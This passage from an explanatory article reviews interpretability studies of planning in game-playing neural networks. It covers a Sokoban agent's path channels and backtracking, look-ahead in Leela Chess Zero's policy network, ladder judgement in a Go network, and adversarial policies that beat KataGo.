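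When a path runs into a wall, the network produces a negative value there. The extension kernels propagate negative values as well as positive ones, so this value travels back along the path and cancels it. Another path can then replace it.

A simplified example of the sequence uses the blocked grid from earlier, with a box (B) in place of the agent and a target (T) in place of the goal.

```
. . . . .
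. # # # .
B . . # T
```

This example uses invented numbers and rules. The box-right channel starts at 1 on the box's square, and the box-down channel starts at 1 on the square above the target. Each step extends the box-right path one square forwards from the box and the box-down path one square backwards from the target. Each new square copies the previous square's value, or takes half of it if the path turns. If a path reaches a wall, it gets −1 there, and the −1 spreads back along the path by one square per step. The example ignores the agent, which in a real level needs room to stand behind the box.

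| Step | Right, box's square | Right, second square | Right, third square | Right, wall | Up, box's square | Pushes on the detour filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 5 of 8 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 6 of 8 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 7 of 8 |
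| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 8 of 8 |

The direct path hits the wall at step 3, and by step 6 the negative value has reached the box. Meanwhile, the detour grows from the target up the right side, along the top and down the left side. It turns twice, so it reaches the box with a value of 0.25. Since "right" is now negative, the agent pushes the box up.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this mechanism on a level where a path runs into a wall and the network has to find another. When they changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the network tried to connect the path through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for cases where the value on a planned square dropped by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the drop in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term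 ones.

They think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, and expect it to rise if those cases are left out. Both figures come from cases that already looked like backtracking. They measure how often the negative value caused the drop, but not how often the agent backtracks or whether it then finds a better route.

### Choosing between paths

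If the corridor in the example had been longer, "up" would have reached the box while "right" was still at 1. The network resolves such conflicts with what Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, so the strongest suppresses the rest. In the longer corridor, "right" would suppress "up" until the pruning reached the box. Long-term channels don't compete this way, so the agent can keep plans for later.

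To test the mechanism, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right and the other right then down. Both routes appeared in the path channels after the first tick, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When they set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

In their first study, the team found no sign that the agent represents two competing plans at once. In this level it does, and there is causal evidence of how it settles on one of them. But the level was built for this purpose, so it doesn't show how often the agent compares two complete routes in ordinary play.

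Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights. All of them developed short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. In the original agent, this pattern emerged after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The measure used to detect it depends only on whether a direction strengthens itself and weakens the others on average, so it doesn't show that the mechanism was strong enough to be useful by then.

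### Comparison with known algorithms

The agent's method has something in common with both textbook bidirectional search, to which Bush and colleagues compared it, and value iteration.

| | Bidirectional search | Value iteration on a map | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it works on | Complete positions | Squares | Squares, with each box considered separately |
| How it spreads | From the start and the goal | From the goal | From boxes and targets |
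| What happens at a dead end | No new positions to explore | The squares keep low values | Negative values spread back |
| How it chooses | Takes the path where the halves meet | Takes the action with the highest value | Lets the strongest direction suppress the others |

Unlike a textbook search with enough time and memory, the agent may miss a solution that exists, because its paths fade with distance and it doesn't keep a single representation of the whole position as it plans. Each layer also has its own version of the plan, which helps the agent search further in a given number of ticks.

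The agent differs most clearly from value iteration in how it treats route length. Value iteration gives a longer route to the same goal a lower value. To test whether the agent does too, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes from a box to a target in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The agent completed both and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with a higher value. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter.

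The agent therefore seems to favour whichever route connects first and to decide close cases by the strength of the values. It usually ends up with short routes because they take fewer updates to complete. Someone watching only the agent's moves could easily conclude that it compares route lengths.

A simpler network solves mazes by such spreading without comparing routes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network trained on 9-by-9 mazes and then run on a 33-by-33 maze. These mazes have only one route between any two points. Judging from plots of its output, the network marks dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, then spreads both marks through the maze. Once all but one of the branches at a junction have filled, it marks the junction positive if any of them was positive and negative otherwise. This is a known method called dead-end filling,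 which finds the route by elimination. The Sokoban agent also spreads negative values from dead ends, but it can hold two possible routes and suppress one.

### Whether the agent has a value function

Taufeeque and colleagues define search as requiring a criterion for choosing among plans. The agent can consider more than one path, so the remaining question is what criterion it uses.

Versions of the work differ on whether the network learns a value function. *Interpreting learned search* argues that path-channel values act much like one, because they carry favorable and unfavorable information along a path and determine which path survives. Most of the text says only that the two are analogous, but the discussion refers to a "learned value function" without that qualification. The slides by Taufeeque and colleagues claim only the "sort of a value function" mentioned earlier. The abstract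 of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the version published at a machine learning conference in 2026, claims part of a transition model and a "planning-like algorithm" but doesn't mention a value function.

The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The winner-takes-all mechanism compares the strengths of directions on a single square. These strengths reflect what has spread along each path, but no known component adds up the value of a whole route. The strengths also don't match the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it loses at least 0.6 more points on a route with six more pushes, yet it chose such a route in the test.

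Taufeeque and colleagues think the network's separate estimate of future reward probably comes from counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate summarizes the plan and is not used to choose it. They have not identified a separate representation of the objective that could be reversed to make the agent prefer worse routes, so their claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer depends on accepting the path-channel values as an objective.

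### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial, and their labels capture a good deal of what the channels contain, but far from everything. In one check of the labels, they predicted each channel's values from the positions of objects and the future moves of the boxes and the agent. For box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual values, compared with 0.21 for predictions from object positions alone. For channels that combine several directions, the correlation was 0.48.

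Some of the agent's behaviour is also still unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first to save walking, and the known mechanisms don't account for when it switches. Its paths tend to head towards boxes and targets up to 10 to 15 squares away instead of spreading in every direction, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it does this. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason. Some of the unidentified channels seem to matter on harder levels, where the agent may rely on undescribed heuristics.

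The tests also examine the mechanisms one at a time, in an otherwise intact network. A stricter test would be to write the proposed algorithm as a separate program and measure how many levels it solves and how often it chooses the same moves as the agent. Even a close match would be evidence only about this network design and this game. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer, or a network trained on another game, might learn a different algorithm.

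## Whether a chess network considers future moves

Unlike Sokoban, chess has an opponent, so a plan must allow for the opponent's replies. The chess network that researchers have examined most closely is part of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. Jenner and colleagues left out the tree search and studied only the policy network, which chooses a move in a single forward pass.

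### The policy network

Leela's policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, and attention can carry information between any two of them in either direction. A slightly smaller Leela network that played on Lichess without search reached ratings above 2600, far higher than most amateurs' ratings.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's policy network, like AlphaZero's, learns from tree searches in games that the engine plays against itself. Jenner and colleagues used a version that learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Because the network learned from search, strong moves alone can't show that it looks ahead.

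To score a move from square s to square t, the network uses its final activations on those two squares and no others. It turns the activations on s into a list of numbers a_s and those on t into another list b_t, then multiplies the two:

logit(s → t) = a_s · b_t

Any information that counts for or against a move must therefore reach the move's starting or ending square by the last layer. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chessformer* that using squares as tokens makes chess networks easier to interpret, because researchers can match activations to places on the board. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers also store later moves on the squares those moves involve.

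The experiments first required retraining the network slightly, because the original takes the seven previous positions as input along with the current one, and altering a whole history is much harder than altering one board. The retrained version uses only the current position and plays equally well.

### A knight sacrifice and 22,500 other puzzles

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, where it checks the king on h8. Black has to take it with the pawn from h7, because the white queen prevents the king from escaping to g8. The capture opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. A player who looked only at the first two moves would see White lose a knight.

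They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. A puzzle stayed in the collection if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave none of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability above 10 percent.
- The full network gave every one of those moves at least 50 percent.
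- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple patterns can solve. The second keeps only puzzles where the full network finds the right line, since otherwise researchers wouldn't know which later moves to look for. The third condition keeps the opponent's reply predictable, because the move after it depends on that reply. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, met all three conditions.

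### Patching the square of a later move

To corrupt the positions, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes per puzzle, each adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that lowered the right move's probability below 10 percent in the full network but barely affected its log odds in the small one, so these changes should matter for a subtle reason. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king.

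They then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the corrupted run into the clean run. In early layers, h6 matters most because the two inputs differ only there. In late layers, g6 matters most because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, h4 matters most, although the rook is still on d4 and won't reach h4 until two moves later.

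The same sequence appears in the averages over all puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the right first move by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the strongest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. That effect averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

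The opponent's reply has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it lands on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. It is also possible that removing information about the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

### From the rook's square to the knight's

If information on h4 affects the choice of the knight move, some part of the network has to carry it to g6. Each attention head computes a 64-by-64 grid of weights that set how much information each square receives from every square. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and the twelfth head of layer 12, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one from the third move's target square to the first move's target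 square.

They set this single number to zero and left everything else intact. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. In most puzzles the drop was smaller. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers in the head all at once had a much smaller effect than zeroing this one. The intervention is very precise, since the network has about 1.5 million such attention numbers.

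Other heads seem to compute what a later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns and found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack, including the king's.

To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would move there. They left open the connection to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move. They used puzzles with more than three moves, in which the third move still has consequences to work out. In 60 percent of these, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other types of piece, or information from a random square, did little, so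 general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues built their probe to resemble L12H12. It takes the first move's target square as given and scores every square y as a possible target for the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first) + c

Here h_y and h_first are the activations on square y and on the first move's target square. The trained matrices U and V reduce each activation from 768 numbers to 32, and c is a constant. The probe converts the 64 squares' scores into probabilities. If the square h4 scored 6 and every other square scored 0, h4 would get a probability of 86 percent.

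On puzzles it was not trained on, the probe identified the third move's target square 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for the random copy of the network. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from. Jenner and colleagues do not report a comparison with the small network's activations, which would have been more informative than the random copy because it could have shown whether a network that fails these puzzles also encodes the third move.

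### Could a recognised pattern explain this?

The choice of difficult puzzles limits how far the results apply to ordinary positions. Sandmann and colleagues, who obtained 23,601 puzzles with the same criteria, argue that the filter does not select for look-ahead mechanisms, which addresses the concern that it produced the effect. The filter uses only the two networks' output probabilities, so it does not guarantee that h4 will matter in layer 10.

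That answers the circularity objection, but the filter doesn't guarantee that heuristics fail on these puzzles either. The full network has about 280 times as many weights as the small one, so it may have learned many more heuristics and could be using them to solve puzzles the small network can't.

Sacrifices are also overrepresented in the chosen puzzles. In 83 percent of them, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent of the original collection. When Jenner and colleagues split the puzzles by whether the two squares match, all the effects were weaker where the squares differ. For L12H12 the result reversed in those puzzles, and the other 4,095 attention numbers together mattered more than the single one. The head may be specialised for sacrifices and do something else in other positions.

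The knight puzzle shows why pattern recognition is hard to exclude. Experienced players know its tactic, in which the king stands on h8, the queen covers g8, and a rook can reach the open file after the pawn has captured. A network that had learned this tactic as one pattern would still need to check that the rook can get to h4 and that nothing can take it there. Patching h4 would disrupt that check, and a probe could read the rook move because that move is part of the pattern. Such a network would produce both results without any general procedure for following moves.

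The evidence from attention heads fits this explanation less easily. The network uses the same head in puzzles with different pieces on different squares, and the piece-movement heads provide reusable information about what a knight, bishop or rook would attack. There are many possibilities between one memorised tactic and a general algorithm, such as a rule that covers every sacrifice in front of a trapped king. Leaving a tactic out of the training games could help show where the network falls in this range. Suppose those games never included a bishop dropping back to h6 to block the rook's check. A network that had learned the tactic as a fixed pattern would probably still play the knight to g6. One that can combine familiar moves in a new way should find the block and reject the sacrifice. None of the experiments on Leela removes a tactic from training.

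### Fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines in the same network. To separate sacrifices from other puzzles, Cruz labelled each puzzle by the squares on which its moves land. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the knight and the pawn both land on the first square and the rook lands on a second. A puzzle whose three moves all land on different squares is a 123.

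The fifth move's target square also affects the choice of the first move, but how much depends on the moves just before it.

| Where the third, fourth and fifth moves land | Example label | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent moves to the square where the player has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
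| The player moves to the square where the opponent has just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The effects follow the same order for the third move. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, they follow it only partly and are small. Probes on the network predict the seventh move's square only slightly better than probes on a random network, which suggests that seven moves is close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

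L12H12 contributes at several of these distances. In puzzles labelled 11223, it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's, and in some longer puzzles it also carries a little from the seventh move's square. Cruz proposes that the head responds to a pattern of captures wherever it occurs in a line of moves, but acknowledges that two groups of puzzles, 12334 and 12344, do not fit this proposal.

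The network uses one head at several depths, which is evidence against a store of entirely separate tactics. But its reliance on particular sequences suggests that it isn't running a general search, which would treat a quiet third move much like a capture. Other results also suggest that parts of the network are specialised. L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more in those that don't. In three-move puzzles labelled 122 or 123, patching any single head has little effect.

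Probes can also recover the opponent's moves, with high accuracy for the nearer ones, but patching the squares of those moves has no clear direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square does not reveal, or it may not use it to choose its move. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

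### Tracing the computation in a newer network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a later Leela network, BT4, without choosing a particular square or head in advance. Like the earlier network, BT4 has 15 layers, but it stores 1,024 numbers per square instead of 768.

A single unit in such a network usually takes part in several unrelated computations, so Lin and colleagues trained substitutes that approximate the outputs of each layer's attention heads and of its feedforward part, which processes each square separately. Each substitute has 16,384 components, called features, but only 30 are active on any square. Because so few are active, many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opponent's knight stands here" or "a bishop could reach this square".

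To trace a decision, they removed one active feature at a time and measured how much the probability of a given move changed. They kept the most influential features and linked those that affect one another. They call the resulting map of the computation behind that move a reasoning pathway.

One of their examples is a knight sacrifice like the one above, in which a knight moves to g6 and a rook then moves to h4. In the pathway for the knight move, some features represent the black pawn's control of g6 and others represent a rook attack from h4. A feature in the final layer then carries the rook attack information to g6. This agrees with Jenner and colleagues' results, although the network and method differ. The example is one selected case, and the substitutes only approximate the original layers.

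BT4 also solves mating puzzles less reliably the longer they are.

| Checkmate in | Accuracy without search (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 of the player's moves | 99.6 |
| 2 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 89.0 |
| 4 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 70.7 |

A network that looks ahead a limited distance should show such a decline, but one that relies on heuristics could too, because longer mates tend to be more complicated and leave more ways for heuristics to fail.

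### A checkmate that the network underrates

In the position that Lin and colleagues analyse in most detail, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7. BT4 assigns this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, slightly less than the 35.8 percent it assigns to a pawn capture on g7. It assigns 26.1 percent to a queen capture elsewhere.

The network does compute much of what makes the checkmate work. White's bishop on d3 supports the queen, and three features carry that information to h7. Strongly suppressing them lowered the probability of the checkmate to 0.7 percent. Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 if a black knight on g7 were not in the way. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for the rook's defence from g7 to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 percent.

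A white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the attack seems to lower the move's probability. Without the pawn, the network gives the checkmate a probability of 91.7 percent. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing the feature that detects it raises the probability almost as far, to 90.6 percent. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes White's queen and king look safe, which favours a more cautious move. Their tests of the intermediate steps in this explanation changed the moves' probabilities by only two to four percentage points. The pawn's influence is therefore well established, but their explanation accounts for only a small part of the effect.

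A search program that looked one move ahead would find this checkmate with or without a pawn on g2, because it would detect that Black has no legal reply. BT4 evidently does not reliably run such a check and act on the result. It fails on only about 4 in 1,000 checkmates of this length, so this failure is not typical. Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles for which an intermediate layer of the older network favours the right move but the final output does not.

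### Whether the network compares lines

Monroe and colleagues cite Jenner and colleagues' results as evidence of "learned planning". Jenner and colleagues made a narrower claim, that the network looks ahead along a single line of play. A network could follow one promising line, find a flaw in it and choose a safe move instead, without examining where that move leads.

Cruz tested whether Leela considers a second line of moves, using puzzles in which it gives two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent each. Each first move also had to have a clear continuation, and the first and third moves of the two lines, A and B, had to land on four different squares. About 600 of some four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, and patching the square of B's third move often did too. The same held with A and B exchanged.

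This is evidence that the network represents something about the later moves of both lines, and that each line's later moves affect its chances of being chosen. It does not require the network to compare the two lines before its output. Move probabilities sum to one, so lowering B's logit raises A's probability even if A's logit stays the same. If A and B are the only moves and both have a logit of 2, each gets 50 percent. If B's logit falls to 1, A's probability rises to 73 percent.

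Two further results suggest that the lines stay largely separate until then. Cruz found that L12H12 carries information from the third move back to the first within each line, with little exchange between them. Lin and colleagues compared the pathways for the two most likely moves in a position. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number that the two sets share by the number that appear in either:

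overlap = shared features / all features in either set

If the two sets share 13 features, they contain 187 different features in total, and the overlap is 7 percent. The overlap averaged 7.05 percent over random positions, compared with 0.17 percent for randomly chosen features. It averaged 8.39 percent where the network was undecided and 1.63 percent where it was confident. In confident positions, removing a feature changed later features in its own pathway by an average of 67.1 percent, and those in the other move's pathway by 1.8 percent.

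Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. Their figures for confident positions need some caution, because the second move there has a probability of at most 10 percent, and they regard pathways for unlikely moves as noisier. The network's design also encourages separate pathways, since each move is scored from its own two squares. Each pathway belongs to a single first move. It may include later moves, as in the knight sacrifice, but it could also consist entirely of facts about the current position. Separate pathways therefore show that the network scores several moves at once, which a network using only heuristics would also do.

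The third of the five criteria for planning is that a network represents the alternatives and chooses according to how they compare. Leela meets this criterion in a limited sense in Cruz's puzzles, because both lines contribute to scores that the output layer compares. But the sample is small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each of the four groups for which Cruz shows results. Also, the two first moves were not equally likely in at least half of the puzzles.

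The experiments provide even less evidence that the network considers alternative replies by the opponent. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles with an obvious reply, and Cruz required Leela to give one reply a probability of at least 70 percent in each line. In the earlier minimax example, capturing the pawn with the queen is a mistake because one of two sensible replies traps the queen. A network that considered only the other reply would value the capture at +2 instead of −8. Neither study tests whether Leela's policy network can recognize such mistakes by representing both replies.

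## When look-ahead does not decide the move: chess and Go

The experiments on Leela's policy network show that information about later moves affects its choice of first move. Other computations also affect that choice and may outweigh the look-ahead. When they do, someone who knew what the look-ahead mechanism had computed could still predict the wrong move. The checkmate that the newer network underrates is one example of a solution being outweighed. Sandmann and colleagues searched systematically for such failures in the older network, which Jenner and colleagues had studied.

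### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to read a move from every layer. Leela rescales its running total after each layer, so the standard lens doesn't suit it. They instead set the outputs of all later layers to zero and kept only the rescaling. In games between the layers, the rating rose from 609 for the first layer to 1,117 for layer 11 and 2,268 for the full network.

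In a "forgotten" puzzle, the network ranks the right first move highest at some earlier layer but not in its output. In one, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 with check, and after White recaptures, a black rook gives checkmate on a1. The network's output instead ranks a pawn advance to b5 highest, by a tiny margin.

| Layer | Queen sacrifice (%) | Pawn to b5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
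| 10 | 33.2 | 25.5 |
| 12 | 41.8 | 33.6 |
| 13 (last but one) | 57.0 | 8.9 |
| Output | 36.0 | 36.1 |

The network's value output gives Black a 99.3 percent chance of winning when the input is the position after the sacrifice, and 0.2 percent when it is the position after the pawn move. For the position before either move, it gives Black only an 8.3 percent chance.

Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles for difficulty, much as Jenner and colleagues did, and kept only those where the network finds the player's remaining moves once the first has been played for it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, just over a quarter of all the solved and forgotten puzzles that passed the filters. Forgotten puzzles are rarer among puzzles of all difficulties. On a general set of 10,000, the network solves 88.6 percent, and the reported figures imply that it forgets about 450.

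The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of them. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate.

A layer can also rank the right move first for a poor reason. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9 percent of the forgotten solutions start with one. In the example above, the first layer gives the queen sacrifice 62.9 percent, probably just because it is a capture. If later layers only removed this bias toward captures, the network would not have discarded a solution it had calculated.

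### The look-ahead tests, repeated

To rule this out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. As in the original experiments, patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect on the first move. In 61.6 percent of puzzles, zeroing the attention weight in L12H12 that links the two moves' target squares had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

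They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95 percent of patches to random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9 percent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test.

Look-ahead could be present without having produced the solution, so Sandmann and colleagues tested 2,068 puzzles in which the network showed look-ahead and still ranked the right move first at layer 13. When they cut the link in L12H12, the right move lost first place in 29.9 percent of the puzzles. Cutting a similar link in the next layer as well raised this to 44.4 percent. When they instead cut the strongest other link in each of the two heads, the figure was 7.5 percent. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other paths. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for many of the forgotten solutions, but heuristics may have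 found the rest.

### A late shift towards safe play

The quiet replacements suggested that the last layers prefer safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written scoring terms from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves change a term on average:

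preference = Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and c is the term's score. Suppose one move raises the safety of the player's king by 10 and another lowers it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 percent has a preference of 7 − 6 = 1, while one that gives them 90 and 10 percent has a preference of 9 − 2 = 7.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Playing strength rises fastest in these late layers, so the shift probably helps in most positions.

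They then tested whether the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats causes the forgetting. They used ordinary games to calculate the direction in the activations that most increases this preference, and steered against that direction at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

The forgotten puzzles can't reveal harm from steering, because the network failed all of them without it. On the general set, the same edit let the network solve 519 more puzzles but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved, raising the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.5 percent. Steering in random directions helped much less.

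Steering also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions that some layer had already found. It may make the network more likely to attack in general, which works more often in puzzles than in ordinary games. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety terms were only proxies for captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms more closely associated with such moves steered somewhat better, but the term for the opponent's threats worked far better than this association would predict.

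There is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting, but how the network implements that preference is unknown. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the final feedforward step must displace it. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one network. Stockfish's terms are also only proxies for whatever the network represents, and they describe the position after a single move.

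### Whether training asked for the wrong move

Leela's policy network learns from a tree search. If that search favored the safe move in these positions, the network would be doing what it was trained to do by favoring it too.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran that search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1 percent of its visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. With a target of 93.1 percent, the right move contributes −0.931 · ln p to the training loss, where p is the probability that the network gives it. For the queen sacrifice, this contribution is 0.52 with layer 13's probability and 0.95 with the output's, so the loss would have penalised the change from layer 13 to the output. Layer 13 matched the target better than the output did in 77.5 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

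The fault is therefore in the network, not its objective. The positions probably never came up in training, so training did not correct the network's behavior on them. The network had learned a preference that lowers the loss on typical positions, and it applied that preference to unusual positions where doing so raises the loss.

The complete engine is less affected, because its search plays out the sacrifice and reaches a position that the value output scores as winning. But the policy network gives the sacrifice a low probability, which the search has to overcome. The engine finds the solution with less searching if it starts from layer 13's probabilities, although the last layer's probabilities help on puzzles that the network already solves.

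### How a Go network judges a ladder

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

A ladder is a forced chase. On the left below, the defender's stone (O) has one liberty left, on its right.

```
. X X . . . .        . X X . . . .
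X O . . . . .        X O O X . . .
. X . . . . .        . X O O X . .
. . . . . . .        . . X . . . .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
```

If the defender extends to the right, the group has two liberties. The attacker (X) fills one of them, so the defender has to extend again. In the position on the right, both players have made three moves and the group is back to one liberty. The chase continues diagonally to the edge of the board, where the attacker captures the whole group. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the way, the group connects to it and escapes. Whether to start a ladder can therefore depend on a stone that the chase would reach only dozens of moves later.

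A study published on an online forum in 2023 examined how the policy network of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, handles this. The network has 40 blocks of convolutional layers with 256 channels each, and each channel is a map of the board, as in the Sokoban agent. Some Go programs use separate code to work out ladders, but Leela Zero receives only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is.

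The test used 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they contained a breaker. The network gave the attacker's next move in the ladder a typical probability of 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one. The experimenter then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the boards without one. Copying only channel 118 in the first five blocks closed 79.9 percent of the gap in log probability, enough to lower the probability from 39.7 percent to about 5.6 percent. The next most important channel closed only 15.7 percent of the gap.

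Several findings suggest that the network recognises a pattern here rather than following the chase move by move. Information can travel at most two points per block in any direction, and channel 118 signals the breaker almost as soon as information about it can arrive. In the diagram, the chase moves one point along the diagonal for every two stones each player places, so a network that followed every stone would have to work through eight moves per block to match that speed.

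Channel 118 also doesn't depend on a ladder being present. When the experimenter moved one of the attacker's stones so that no ladder existed, the channel hardly changed, although the network's preferred moves did. The channel may detect only a defending stone in a certain direction, a signal that later blocks use if they find a ladder. The network also judged ladders much less accurately when the chase so far was shorter or longer than on the test boards. The experimenter attributed this to the rarity of long ladders in real games, but a procedure that followed the moves should depend less on familiar lengths.

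The explanation is incomplete. The experimenter identified 154 channels in the first four blocks that help form the signal, but together they accounted for only about 40 percent of its effect. The study also did not test whether the network represents the moves in between. Still, the signal in channel 118 predicts most of the change in the network's choice, which is more than the look-ahead signal does in the forgotten chess puzzles.

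### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Shortcuts that work in nearly every game can fail badly against an opponent that looks for the exceptions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which combines a network with tree search. The opponent won 97 percent of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits per move, and could still win when KataGo made ten million.

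This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The opponent otherwise plays badly, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer has proposed an explanation based on eyes, which are empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The network may judge safety by passing a count of eyes from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring of stones, the count can travel round and include the same eye twice, so a group with one eye appears to have two.

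Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker (%) |
|---|---|
| Practice games that start from hand-made ring positions | 56 |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42 |
| A transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78 |

The defended programs made 65,536 visits per move in these games. The first two defences both worked well against the attacks used in training, but the new attackers beat them with rings of a different size or with different stones inside. People hardly notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to defend against.

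The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker was trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program that had gone through the nine rounds. It won 81 percent of games against that program at 512 visits per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

The transformer result counts against convolution as the cause, because attention can connect distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program trained only against itself never plays an opponent that exploits its blind spot.

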